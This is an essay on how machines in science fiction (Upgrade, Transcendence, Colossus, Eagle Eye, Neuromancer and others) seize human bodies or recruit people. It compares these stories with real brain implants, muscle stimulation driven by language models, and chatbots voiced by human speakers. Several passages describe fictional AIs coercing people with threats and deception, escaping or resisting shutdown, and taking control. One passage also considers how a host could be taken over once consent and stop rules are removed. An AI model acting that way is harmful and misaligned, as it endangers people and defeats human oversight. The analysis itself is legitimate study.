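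A program can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Suppose someone builds a program that ranks plans by how many paralysed patients end up walking. A plan for a surgeon to implant the program in a patient scores one, and a plan to keep it in the laboratory scores zero, so the program picks the implant. It has no dopamine and no desire for physical sensation. It needs a body as a means to its goal, just as a chess program may need to capture a rook.

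Asma could object that this isn't really wanting, since the goal is only a number that matters to the people who chose it. He may be right about the word, but the program would still choose the plan, and it would still hire people and send messages if it could. Asma leaves some room for this when he says that goals can direct action and that some are "representational", meaning that the mind works from a description of the result. But he says none of this amounts to agency without a body or a nervous system. That is a serious point about consciousness, his real subject, but whether the program felt anything would matter little to a victim of its plan.

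The reply explains how a bodiless program could come to seek a body, but it doesn't fit STEM well because STEM's stated aim is to become human. By the time it gets into Grey's neck, STEM already has a billionaire to give orders, hired killers and a way into other people's cars. A program with that much help has little need for a body, but STEM wants one for its own sake. It even kills Keen, its most useful helper.

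STEM may want Grey's body only as a means to something else. Keen can switch STEM off from a distance, so a body with the guard removed might let it escape. Bonney points out that the film doesn't reveal what STEM plans to do after it walks away, so it could also have a further project that requires passing as human. But if STEM only wanted to survive, Grey would be a poor choice, because he needs food and sleep, will grow old, and could be shot. Copies on several distant computers would be much safer.

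So Asma's objection still has some force. A program could pursue the goal of becoming human without emotion, as it could any other goal, but that doesn't explain why it would have this one, and nobody in the film seems to have given it to STEM. Keen built STEM to help paralysed people move, though STEM may have picked up the wish to be human from people.

Oddly, if Asma is right, STEM might begin to want things only after achieving its goal, because at the end of the film it is connected to a living brain with a dopamine system.

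### Older stories of possession

In *Leigh Whannell’s Most Underrated Sci-Fi Thriller Deserves a Closer Look*, Francisco compares *Upgrade* to *Venom*, a superhero film from the same year in which an alien lives inside a journalist and fights with his body. Both belong to a long line of science fiction that gives the old idea of demonic possession a biological explanation.

The best-known early example is Robert Heinlein's novel *The Puppet Masters* (1951), in which slugs from Saturn's moon Titan attach themselves to people and control them. A slug knows everything its host knows, so it can pass for him among his friends and colleagues. Critics often read such stories as being about communism, since in them anyone might secretly be working for the enemy. In the film *Invaders from Mars* (1953), the Martians turn people into saboteurs with crystals at the base of the skull, close to where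 Keen puts STEM.

Later writers varied the terms on which parasites occupy their hosts. The Yeerks in K. A. Applegate's *Animorphs* books have to leave their hosts every three days to feed, which gives the hosts a brief chance to resist. In the *Stargate* series, the Goa'uld seize their hosts by force, while the Tok'ra, a faction of the same species, share a body only with the host's agreement. In *Upgrade*, STEM starts out sharing Grey's body much as the Tok'ra would and ends by seizing it like the Goa'uld. STEM is also weaker than these parasites at first, because it can't read Grey's thoughts and has to persuade him by talking.

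Asma's objection doesn't apply to the older stories. A slug is alive, so it can be hungry or afraid, and nobody needs to explain why it wants a host. Whannell replaced the slug with a chip, which made the invader more familiar to people who own phones but left it without an obvious motive.

In a planned television sequel, people would have used the chip to control other people. Its showrunner, Tim Walsh, says in Ick's *It Was Like ‘A Clockwork Orange,’ But With STEM* that the series was about putting the chip into criminals to reform them. The streaming service Peacock dropped the series after the scripts were written. A convict offered the implant would be in much the same position as Grey, because someone else would decide what the alternatives were.

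In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019), an AI called Control takes a human host by force. Control is a program that assesses threats for Section 31, a secret intelligence organisation. It can already impersonate officers with holograms, but it wants an enormous archive of alien data aboard the starship *Discovery* that would make it fully conscious. So it captures Leland, a Section 31 captain, and injects him with microscopic machines that take over his body. As Leland, it can give orders to his staff, walk onto ships and fight.

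Control's motive is easier to defend than STEM's. It uses Leland's body and rank to get the data, and would presumably have taken a more convenient officer if there had been one. It later uses a second officer's body to set a trap. Because Control doesn't ask permission, it doesn't need months of manipulation, but it does need to get its victim within reach of a needle. Leland shows no sign of fighting back once the machines are in him, so Control avoids the trouble STEM has with Grey. Control's weakness is physical. Philippa Georgiou, one of Leland's former colleagues, lures the body into a chamber and magnetises it, which destroys the machines inside.

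## Could a machine really move a person's body?

In *Upgrade*, one chip reads the movements Grey intends, signals his muscles to contract, and finally replaces his will with its own. Real devices usually do only one of the first two. Several companies can now read a person's intended movements or words well enough to run a computer. Moving muscles with electricity is a much older technique, but it is still clumsy. Nobody has built a device that replaces a person's will, and it isn't obvious that better reading or stimulation would lead to one.

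### How a brain-spine interface works

Grey's chip, as Keen first presents it, resembles a real device called a brain-spine interface. Walking depends on nerve cells in the lower spinal cord, and most spinal injuries leave these cells intact but cut them off from the brain. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to carry the brain's commands past the injury. The participant was a 38-year-old man who had damaged his spinal cord in a cycling accident ten years earlier. He had received a spinal stimulator in an earlier trial, which let him step with a walker, but he had stopped improving.

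The interface works in five steps:

1. Two titanium implants, each five centimetres across, replace discs of bone in the man's skull. Their electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, above the area that controls his legs, and record its electrical activity.
2. A headset powers the implants through the skin and passes the recordings to a portable computer.
3. Software estimates which joint he is trying to move, if any, and separately how far and in which direction.
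4. The computer sends an updated command every 300 milliseconds to a pulse generator in his abdomen.
5. The generator sends current through 16 electrodes over his lower spinal cord. Different combinations of electrodes activate different groups of muscles, such as those that lift the thigh.

The team had to tailor both halves of this system to him. He sat and tried to move each hip, knee and ankle while the implants recorded, so that the software could learn to recognize each attempt. The team also worked out which currents moved which of his muscles.

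When he had only his hips to control, he reached 97 percent accuracy in under two minutes. When the software had to distinguish six joints and a resting state, accuracy fell to 74 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing, and the delay was about a second. But walking needs fewer distinctions, and after five minutes of calibration he could walk with crutches. He lost the ability to step as soon as the researchers turned the interface off, and could step again when they turned it back on. He also climbed stairs and ramps, and used the system at home for seven months. After 40 sessions of training, though, he could walk with crutches even with the interface off.

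Lorach and colleagues tested the method on one man with a partial injury, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well it will suit other injuries.

In principle, something other than his brain could control the stimulator. The researchers tried a version of this by using motion sensors on his feet to time the same stimulation. Its timing often didn't match his intentions, and he walked worse. An AI that sent its own commands to his spine would probably do worse still, because he was the one keeping his balance and holding the crutches.

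Even without a brain implant, stimulation can help paralysed people move. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes a 2022 study in which programmed patterns of stimulation enabled three people with complete paralysis to stand, walk, cycle and swim within a day. Some newer systems also send information to the brain. According to *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*, researchers have combined stimulation below an injury, which helps the legs move, with stimulation above it, which gives people some sense of where their legs are.

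### What brain implants can do in 2026

The best-known new brain-computer interfaces let people control a computer, but they don't move the body. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, places an implant in the skull and uses a robot to thread fine electrodes into the brain. Software then turns the movements a person intends into commands for a computer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The trial may include people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells for voluntary movement. Silverman notes that the implant doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

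It can move machines, though. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a July video from Neuralink in which a participant drives an electric wheelchair by thought. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a study of robotic arms, a study that decodes words, and a planned study to restore some vision. The vision implant would have to send signals into the brain as well as read from it. So far the company has tried it in a blind cat.

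Neuralink's rivals are at various stages:

- Synchron threads its implant through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. It was preparing for its own pivotal trial in June, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).
- Paradromics began human trials this year. In September it announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.
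- Cortec, a German company, has an implant that both reads and stimulates. One patient recovering from a stroke has used it for treatment and to control a computer, reports Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*.

STEM can't read Grey's thoughts, but the Paradromics implant picks up the words its user intends to say. These devices send commands from the person to a machine, such as a wheelchair or a computer. An AI connected to such an implant might learn what someone was trying to do, but it couldn't use the implant to lift their arm.

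### Why electricity is bad at moving hands

To lift a person's arm, the AI would need muscle stimulation, which uses electric current to make muscles contract. The current can come from pads on the skin or electrodes inside the body, and the person doesn't have to intend the movement. Doctors have used implanted systems to restore hand movements since the 1980s. *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces* (Mender, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 220 people have regained fixed grips this way.

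A fixed grip is much easier to produce than free movement. The forearm has many small muscles in several layers, and current meant for one easily reaches its neighbours. *Simulation of FES on the forearm with muscle-specific activation resolution* explains that this is why common uses of skin electrodes do little more than open and close the hand.

Stimulated muscles also tire quickly. In normal movement, the body rotates the work among groups of muscle fibres, which fire at different moments. Stimulation activates the same groups every time, all at once. Clinical papers often add that stimulation uses the big, easily tired fibres first, reversing the natural order, but *Physiological Basis of Skeletal Muscle Electrical Stimulation in Heart Failure* rejects this explanation and holds that stimulation doesn't select fibres by type. Researchers have tried different pulse patterns and electrode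 positions, but *Electrical stimulation in upper limb assistance* reports that none has become an accepted remedy.

More current produces more force, but pain limits how much can be used. In *Sonomyography accurately captures joint kinematics during volitional and electrically stimulated motion*, the stimulation settings varied a lot between people, and a participant with cerebral palsy became uncomfortable before the current was strong enough to produce the full movement. Stimulation is also a poor way to teach someone how hard to push. In *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation to Improve User’s Recall*, Guru, Nith and Lopes (2026) found that people pushed much too hard when they tried to reproduce a force they had felt through stimulation.

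Mender and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to STEM's control of Grey. They implanted electrodes in the forearm muscles of two monkeys, then temporarily paralysed each monkey's hand with a nerve block. A computer picked a target position for the wrist and fingers, regardless of what the monkey wanted, and adjusted the current to move the hand there. It succeeded in more than 80 percent of trials.

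The task would be easy for a monkey. Each target covered more than a fifth of the range of movement, and the computer had ten seconds to reach it and hold it for half a second. Because the muscles tired, the researchers used only the middle half of the range. They typically had to adjust the stimulation settings for each experiment, and currents meant for the fingers also bent the wrist, because the muscles that move the fingers cross it. The controller changed its command so gradually that going from one extreme to the other would have taken about eight seconds. A faster controller is surely possible, but this one was far too slow for a knife fight like the one STEM wins.

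In a separate test, one of the monkeys used a brain implant to move a virtual hand on a screen. The team hopes to combine the two techniques so that paralysed people can move their own hands. The brain would then choose the target again.

### Letting a language model choose the movements

Until recently, a programmer had to decide in advance which muscles a stimulator would activate for each task. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) gave that job to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images. The user wears glasses with a camera and microphone, and a suit that tracks posture and has 80 stimulation channels. Someone struggling with an unfamiliar window can say "EMS, help me" (EMS stands for electrical muscle stimulation). The model uses the camera image to write instructions for opening the window, turns these into body movements, and picks matching stimulations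 from a library.

A simpler program then checks the plan against the limits of human joints. The model's plan for the window included an impossible 180-degree turn of the wrist, so the program spread the turn over the elbow and shoulder. The system announces which parts of the body it will move and waits for the user to agree. It stops if the user tells it to or moves the other way.

The researchers wrote their own stimulation sequences for 12 tasks and scored the system's plans by how far they differed from these, with extra penalties for serious mistakes. The full system averaged 15.4, compared with 45.6 for GPT-4.1 with only a basic list of possible movements. The full system never matched the experts perfectly and took about 24 seconds to produce a plan.

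Twelve volunteers then tried six tasks each, such as opening a childproof pill bottle. The researchers prepared the stimulation in advance, to avoid the wait, and put deliberate errors into five of the tasks. The volunteers still succeeded in 92 percent of the trials. In about two-thirds of all trials, they noticed something wrong and told the system to try again. Sometimes they worked around the mistake instead. When the current shook one man's left hand while he held a spray can in his right, he shook his right hand himself.

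That success rate reflects the volunteers' contribution more than the machine's. The volunteers aimed the tools, supplied extra force where the current was too weak, and ignored instructions that made no sense. Nobody attempted the tasks without stimulation, so we can't rule out that some would have succeeded without it. Ho and colleagues wanted to help people learn unfamiliar movements. People's tendency to treat the current as a hint is useful for that, but it would hinder a machine trying to take over a body.

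Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a similar device, Human Operator, whose website carries the line "We gave AI a body". Euronews (2026) reports that in demonstrations it guides people to wave, play piano notes and make an OK sign. According to MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, the device sends requests to Anthropic's model Claude and stimulates the fingers and wrist, so it controls little of the body beyond the forearm.

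A more capable model would make better plans, but it would still have to carry them out through the same electrodes. The problem looks much easier in simulation, where software can activate each muscle precisely. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) presents a single controller that reproduces hundreds of human movements by activating the muscles of a full simulated body. Adapting it to new movements takes a few hours. Choosing which muscles to use may therefore be less of an obstacle than reaching them in a living person.

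### Speaking a chatbot's words aloud

A machine can also use someone's body without stimulating any muscles, by telling the person what to say. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram himself supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) replaced Milgram with a chatbot and called the combination of person and program an echoborg. A trained speaker wore a hidden earpiece and repeated the chatbot's replies as she heard them.

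In one experiment, 41 people questioned two partners for ten minutes and tried to tell which was human. One partner was a person and the other was Cleverbot, a chatbot that reuses lines from its past conversations. All 21 people who read the replies on a screen picked the human correctly. The other 20 heard two women speak the replies, and 18 of them were right. Having a human body raised Cleverbot's average score for seeming human from about 2 to about 4 out of 10, but it rarely fooled people who were looking for a machine.

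The body mattered more when people were unsure what they were dealing with. Corti and Gillespie told 58 participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or a person pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read them on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite the speaker.

In the last experiment, the researchers told 41 people, without mentioning chatbots, that they would chat with another participant, then connected them to Cleverbot or one of two prize-winning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker in person.

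Most of those 20 still thought something was wrong. Fifteen suspected that the woman was acting or using a script, and some guessed that the study was about talking to shy or autistic people. They also felt less comfortable than those who had used the screen. The pauses probably contributed. Replies took four to six seconds on average because a researcher in another room had to type each participant's words into the chatbot and read its answer into a microphone.

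In *The Body That Speaks*, a later review of their work, Corti and Gillespie attribute this strangeness to the chatbots rather than to the use of a human speaker. That seems right, because chatbots of that period often matched patterns in the latest message and lost track of the conversation. Today's language models are far better at staying on topic, so a person repeating their words would probably arouse less suspicion than the women in 2015 did.

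The speaker in these experiments is a human intermediary like Isabella in *Her*, but she speaks for the machine rather than moving for it.

### What it would take to make someone a host

Someone who wanted to turn a person into a host would first have to implant the hardware. The man in Lausanne needed separate operations on his skull and spine, which surgeons and engineers planned in detail. Electrodes on the skin avoid surgery, but a person can pull them off unless the machine controls both arms well enough to prevent it.

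Calibration would be another problem. An operator can learn which current bends a finger by watching the finger, even if the person doesn't cooperate. But learning to read someone's intentions requires the person to attempt particular movements when asked, and an unwilling person could attempt the wrong ones. Settings that work for one body may fail or cause pain in another, and Mender and colleagues had to keep adjusting theirs even for the same monkey.

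Ho and colleagues' system waits for the user's permission and stops when the user resists, but a programmer could remove both rules, much as Jamie removes STEM's input guard. The user could still resist with their own muscles. A paralysed person couldn't, so it makes sense that the host in *Upgrade* is quadriplegic. The nerve block left Mender's monkeys similarly unable to resist.

Even without the person's resistance, the machine would have a hand that opens and closes, tires quickly, and can't safely use a knife. It would also have to keep the rest of the body upright. The person would still be awake and want something else, because bending an arm with a current doesn't change what the person wants.

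An earpiece avoids nearly all of this. The women who spoke for the chatbots needed some training, but they walked into the room, sat down and kept their balance without a computer's help, and they could have taken the earpiece out.

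## How do fictional machines get groups of people to work for them?

STEM needs only one body in *Upgrade*, but a machine that wants to build a laboratory or seize a city needs many. Some fictional machines use control, overriding people's wills by hypnosis or through something in their heads. Others use inducement, giving people a reason to obey, such as money, a threat or a false story.

### WOTAN's labour force

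*The War Machines*, a four-part *Doctor Who* serial that the BBC broadcast in June and July 1966, is an early example of a machine controlling people on a large scale. WOTAN (Will Operating Thought ANalogue) is a computer at the top of London's new Post Office Tower. Its makers are about to link it to other major computers around the world. WOTAN has concluded that humans can't develop the world any further and that machines should rule, but it has no hands or weapons.

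Tardis Wiki's *The War Machines (TV story)* describes how the computer WOTAN recruits its first helpers within hours. It uses a buzzing sound to hypnotise people nearby, first its inventor, Professor Brett, and then Major Green, head of security at the tower that houses it. Green telephones a nightclub and puts WOTAN on the line to Dodo, the Doctor's travelling companion, who falls under its control too. Brett then fetches Professor Krimpton, a leading electronics expert, and Green stops Krimpton from leaving until WOTAN controls him as well. WOTAN hypnotises the rest of its skilled workers over the telephone.

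Green picks the building sites, Brett supervises construction and Krimpton prepares the programs. In a warehouse in Covent Garden, Brett hands out blueprints for the War Machines, heavily armed mobile computers rather like tanks. Other workers unload parts in a customs shed near the airport. WOTAN wants twelve machines, and the first is ready for testing the next day. The programme's makers built only one War Machine and changed the number on it between scenes.

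WOTAN's plan relies on human labour first and then on robots. Because the computer will need people much less once the robots exist, it treats its workers as expendable. Green tests a War Machine's weapons on a labourer, who dies at once. WOTAN spares Ben, a captured sailor, only while he is useful.

WOTAN hypnotises its labourers, so it doesn't have to spend time advertising, negotiating or paying, but they still need time to assemble each machine. They work until they collapse, and WOTAN sends for more. WOTAN also relies on a supply of finished parts, which would probably take much longer to make than to assemble. Even for people who work without breaks, building twelve armed vehicles in about two days is absurdly fast.

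The control isn't perfect either. Brett's secretary, Polly, catches Ben escaping but goes back to moving crates without raising the alarm. When Green questions her, she can't explain why, and then she remembers that Ben was her friend. Ben warns the Doctor, who traps one of the War Machines with electromagnets, reprograms it and sends it up the tower to destroy WOTAN. The hypnosis ends at once, and Brett remembers nothing.

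### How Will Caster builds a town

*Transcendence* (2014), directed by Wally Pfister and written by Jack Paglen, follows the same order in more detail, over two years. Anti-technology terrorists shoot AI researcher Will Caster with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife, Evelyn, and their friend Max Waters copy his mind into a computer. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film traces the idea to Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1943), in which a brain without a body gains great mental powers and tries to dominate others.

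Evelyn does nearly all the physical work at first. Prisco (2014) recounts in *"Transcendence" A Movie Review* how she steals quantum processors from the couple's locked laboratory and sets them up in an abandoned warehouse with Max's help. Max soon doubts that the program is really Will and wants to shut it down, so Evelyn throws him out. When the terrorist group RIFT comes to destroy the equipment, she connects Will to the internet and he escapes. Love and grief make her about as effective a human intermediary as someone controlled by WOTAN's telephone call.

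Next, Will makes a fortune on the stock market, which is a sensible plan for a disembodied AI because trading doesn't require a body. But a trader needs money to start with, and other traders would notice if one account kept winning. Will also needs someone to own the money. Evelyn can sign contracts and answer a bank's questions, so he doesn't have to invent a false owner.

According to The Washington Times (2014), the money pays for a remote, solar-powered computing facility in the desert. Grantland's *Nano Tech* says the couple buy a small town, Brightwood, for it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2014) describes "an army of construction workers" building the data centre underground. Hiring builders is the most realistic step in the film, because builders work from plans for wages and have no particular reason to ask whether their client is alive.

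The laboratory then develops nanomachines that can repair almost anything, including people. Prisco finds the film's science more plausible than most of Hollywood's but thinks this part is overstated. The machines close wounds almost at once, although new tissue needs raw materials and energy, and even a perfect design would need testing. Will has two years to do what thousands of researchers haven't managed in decades, and faster thinking alone wouldn't be enough.

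Will's first patient is Martin, a construction worker. Will sees robbers attack him outside the facility through his cameras, and Evelyn gets him inside. Will heals Martin and makes him strong enough to lift an 800-pound object. Mind Matters' *Transcendence Review, Part 2* (2022) explains that Will also puts a transponder, a device that receives and sends signals, into Martin's skull. Will then takes over Martin's body to touch Evelyn, who recoils. Unlike Isabella, who volunteered for the similar failed evening in *Her* and could go home, Martin is a host.

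A video of Martin's new strength brings more people to Brightwood. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, says that RIFT posts it in the hope of turning the public against Will, while Mind Matters says Will lets it circulate to attract people. Both accounts could be true. Sick people come to Brightwood, Will heals them, and they join his network as "hybrids". Grantland credits them with building the solar farm. Will began by paying strangers to build things, but the hybrids come to him and are much stronger than those builders.

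Finally, Will releases particles that spread from the soil through the water cycle, and prints himself a living body identical to the one he lost. By then he has hundreds of cameras, a laboratory and a crew that does whatever he wants, so he doesn't need a body to get anything done and wants one for its own sake, or at least to be with Evelyn. This motive is easier to understand than STEM's because Will used to be a man. He is also more prudent than Ultron, because he makes his body only when his work is nearly finished.

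### Patients or an army?

Will's hybrids can look like patients or soldiers. Grantland calls them "indestructible drones and minions". When an FBI agent and Will's old mentor, Joseph Tagger, visit Brightwood, they decide that Will is building an army. Baum, who works on catastrophic risks, points out that Will makes people healthier, stronger and at least as happy as before, and cleans up the environment.

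Viewers get little evidence of what the hybrids think. Mind Matters criticizes the film for not showing how it feels to be possessed, or how parents react as Will connects their sick children to his machine. Baum's claim that the patients are at least as happy therefore rests mostly on how they look. Will tells his visitors that the hybrids remain autonomous and can also act in unison, but there is no sign that he asked Martin before using Martin's body to touch Evelyn. Agreeing to treatment for injuries doesn't give Will permission to use a patient's body this way, even if the treatment works.

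The FBI and RIFT eventually join forces and shell the facility. The hybrids defend it as an army would, but Will uses his particles to pin the attackers down rather than kill them. Evelyn has lost faith in him and has returned with a computer virus that can delete him. The shelling wounds her and destroys much of Will's power supply. RIFT's leader, Bree, threatens to kill Max unless Will takes the virus, and Will has only enough power to heal Evelyn or upload the virus, but not both. She asks him to save Max. Will accepts the virus and dies with her, and the world loses the internet and its electricity.

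Three years later, Max visits the couple's old garden, where a Faraday cage (a metal mesh that blocks radio signals) has protected a few of the particles. A drop of water falls from a sunflower into a puddle of oil and cleans it. SF Encyclopedia concludes that Will's motive was probably benign, and that he must have been complicit in his own death because he could surely have found a way to survive. Prisco suspects most viewers leave believing that the program was Will and that he wanted to help.

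The ending supports the view that Will meant well and that his patients benefited, but it doesn't show that they were free. They fought for him, and nobody finds out whether any of them could have refused. Even if Will had good intentions and never killed anyone, he still had an army, and Tagger had no way to check his intentions at the time.

Baum thinks that whether the characters were right to destroy Will depends on how long the blackout lasts. If people can rebuild their electronics, he approves, because humanity gets time to think more carefully before it launches another AI. If the loss is permanent, he thinks they made a terrible mistake, since humanity could never settle space and Will was more likely than not to keep doing good. He lists seven factors in the decision, including Will's own happiness, but none of them is whether the hybrids could refuse an order. That seems a large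 omission, because if Will can take over anyone he has healed, and his particles are in the rain, everyone's freedom depends on him staying kind.

### A.L.I.E. needs people to say yes

In the third season of the television series *The 100* (2016), the AI A.L.I.E. can control people only if they accept a chip. She has already killed most of humanity with nuclear missiles because she decided there were too many people. Her followers now offer the survivors the chip, which they swallow. It ends their pain and lets their minds enter a simulated city, the City of Light. It also lets A.L.I.E. watch through their eyes and direct what they do.

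At first she finds plenty of willing people, because the survivors have had dreadful lives. Raven, a mechanic with a badly injured leg, takes the chip to stop the pain and later discovers that it has also taken some of her memories. This is a better offer than most villains make, and some people might accept it even if they knew they would lose memories.

Others refuse, so A.L.I.E. starts to force them. She makes Raven cut her own wrists in front of Abby, a doctor who cares about Raven, and Abby takes the chip to save Raven's life. Later, A.L.I.E.'s followers torture people until they give in. She can use each person she controls to coerce their friends, so the rule about consent slows her down less as her network grows.

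Like STEM's input guard, the rule doesn't limit how the machine gets consent. A better rule would reject consent given under threat, but A.L.I.E. would then have to judge why a person was agreeing, and she would have a strong incentive to accept doubtful cases. That rule still wouldn't have protected Raven, who agreed without being threatened because she was in pain and didn't know about the memories.

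### Threats in *Colossus*

A machine that relies on threats does not need to control people's minds, but it needs some way to hurt them. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States government has already given the computer Colossus control of the country's nuclear missiles. Colossus sits inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and defences that nobody can get through. Its designer, Charles Forbin, made it impossible to switch off so that an enemy could not disable it.

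Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other side's territory. The governments quickly restore the link, and Colossus intercepts one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. After that, people obey Colossus. On its orders, Soviet agents kill Guardian's creator, and technicians start to aim missiles at countries it doesn't yet control. Like WOTAN, Colossus expects people to build the machines that will make it stronger, and it plans a much larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave.

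The people who obey Colossus keep plotting against it. Forbin persuades it to give him privacy with a colleague, Cleo Markham, by pretending that she is his mistress, and the two use the time to plan. Some programmers try to overload it during routine maintenance. The two governments secretly replace the triggers in the missiles with fakes, a job that should take three years. When Colossus orders the governments to aim the missiles at new targets, they are delighted, because the work gives their technicians an excuse to open more missiles.

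Colossus has been watching the whole time. It has the programmers executed and later detonates two missiles in place, killing thousands. It wins only because it can see nearly everything. With worse surveillance, it would have ended up giving orders backed by missiles that didn't work.

### Wintermute's hired crew

Wintermute, an AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), needs only a few people and recruits each one in a different way. It is half of a larger mind and has a built-in need to join the other half, Neuromancer. The law strictly limits AI, and the last step in joining them requires a person to go to a wealthy family's home in space and speak a password at a terminal there.

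Case is a hacker who can't work because a former employer damaged his nervous system. Wintermute's team repairs the damage, then plants a slow poison in his body that they will remove only if he finishes the job. Molly, a hired fighter, works mainly for money. Both intermediaries know that somebody is using them, but they take a while to find out who.

Their leader, Armitage, is harder to classify. He believes in his orders and needs no implant to make him obey, but Wintermute created the personality that holds this belief. It built that personality over what was left of Willis Corto, a soldier mentally broken by a disastrous mission. Near the end the personality fails. Corto returns, thinks he is back on the old mission, and climbs into a lifeboat, where Wintermute kills him by jamming the hatch open.

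Riviera, another member of the crew, betrays the team, but Case and Molly still get the password by winning over 3Jane, the only family member awake in the house. Wintermute and Neuromancer merge, the survivors get their money, and Case is rid of the poison. Wintermute gives up almost nothing by keeping the bargain, and doing so leaves it with no enemies among the people who know what it did. Gibson's burglars are almost the only workers in these stories who benefit from the arrangement and keep their own minds.

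### Phone calls in *Eagle Eye*

In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a Pentagon intelligence-gathering supercomputer called ARIIA uses threats and deception to make people work for it. ARIIA advises the government to call off an attack in Balochistan, but the government goes ahead, and Americans die in the reprisals. ARIIA concludes that it has a duty to remove the country's leaders, and plans to blow them up during the president's State of the Union address.

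ARIIA starts by making it impossible for Jerry Shaw, a copy shop worker, to refuse. He comes home to find money in his bank account and his flat full of weapons, and a woman's voice on the phone warns him that the FBI is coming. He ignores the warning, and the FBI arrests him. ARIIA arranges his escape and pairs him with Rachel Holloman, whom it recruits by threatening her young son, who is on a train to Washington with his school band. It helps the pair by changing traffic lights and moving cranes. When another recruit tries to walk away, it brings down a power line on him.

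Most of ARIIA's helpers don't know what their tasks are for. A gem cutter shapes an explosive crystal and sets it in a necklace. Another man puts the trigger inside Rachel's son's trumpet. Rachel wears the necklace to the Capitol, where her son's band is due to play for the president, and a particular note will set off the bomb. Each task looks odd but harmless to someone who doesn't know about the others. Steven Spielberg took the idea for the film from Isaac Asimov's story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), in which a computer has a teenage boy carry out a series of tasks that would destroy the computer, without telling him their purpose.

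ARIIA needs Jerry for his body, not his work. His identical twin, Ethan, worked with ARIIA and locked its plan behind a biometric check before ARIIA killed him, so ARIIA needs Jerry to pass the check. This is a more believable reason to want a particular person than STEM has for wanting Grey. ARIIA doesn't want to live in Jerry's body and needs it only until the lock opens.

But Jerry can still think for himself. He persuades an FBI agent, Tom Morgan, that he is innocent, and Morgan helps him reach the Capitol. Jerry fires a gun into the air, which stops the concert before the fatal note.

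### Is it easier to control people or persuade them?

In most of these stories, controlling people directly takes more preparation than threatening or paying them. A.L.I.E. needs a chip for each person, Will needs a laboratory that takes two years to build, and an earlier computer, in *The Invisible Boy*, has to get implants into people's heads. WOTAN avoids this work only because its writers let it hypnotise people by telephone. A machine can begin threatening or paying people with a call, but it has to learn what each person wants or fears. That would be slow for a human blackmailer with a thousand victims, but much faster for a machine like ARIIA, which reads everybody's records.

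A machine that controls people also has to tell them what to do. In John Barnes's novel *Candle* (2000), the AI One True runs a copy of a program called Resuna in each human brain, so it doesn't have to direct billions of people one by one. But when one man in the Colorado mountains remains beyond its reach, One True calls a retired mercenary back to work because he is good at hunting such people. Control is more useful when it leaves a person's skills intact, as it does when WOTAN controls Krimpton and Ultron controls Cho.

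Both kinds of worker are unreliable. WOTAN's labourers can't plot against it, but they work until they collapse, and an old friendship weakens its control over Polly. Forbin and Jerry stay alert and capable, and they use those abilities against the machines they work for. Evelyn, the best helper any of these machines has, comes to fear what Will does to people, and she is able to bring him the virus because he trusts her more than anyone else.

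Secrecy is difficult either way. WOTAN's victims act so strangely that their friends notice. Brett turns up late to a press conference and isn't himself, and Dodo is suddenly rude. Jerry behaves much like any frightened man, but he has information he could give the FBI. The gem cutter is safer for ARIIA than either kind of helper because he behaves normally and knows little. Colossus makes no effort at secrecy once it has fired a missile. The video that attracts Will's patients also leads the government to him, so he can't keep his work secret.

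The groups differ most in what happens when someone switches the machine off. WOTAN's workforce and its ten remaining War Machines stop at once. A.L.I.E.'s followers also wake up as soon as the heroine, Clarke, finds the kill switch in the City of Light, but they remember what they did, and their pain comes back. Will's patients have more to lose, because the virus disables the particles that healed them. Anyone who wanted to free them would have to consider whether they would stay healed, which helps protect Will.

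People who believe in a machine's orders can keep following them after the machine is destroyed. In *Eagle Eye*, two investigators destroy ARIIA under the Pentagon, but it has already sent the go-ahead. Rachel's son knows nothing about the bomb or the computer, so he keeps playing his trumpet until Jerry fires a gun.

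## Why would a machine want a child?

In *Eagle Eye*, ARIIA's helper hides the trigger of a bomb in a boy's trumpet so that nobody at the Capitol will find it. The supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) uses a ten-year-old to repair a robot it can't touch, and Samaritan, an AI in the television series *Person of Interest*, uses a boy as its spokesman. Proteus IV in *Demon Seed* (1977) and the Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) want offspring, which is harder to explain, since a program can already copy itself.

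### The boy who repairs the robot

The computer in *The Invisible Boy* sits in an underground laboratory and contains all human knowledge. Only its operator, Dr. Tom Merrinoe, may use it. According to TCM's *The Invisible Boy*, Merrinoe is frustrated that his son, Timmie, won't learn mathematics, and he asks the computer for advice. It replies that it can't reach conclusions without meeting the boy, so Merrinoe leaves Timmie alone with it one Saturday afternoon.

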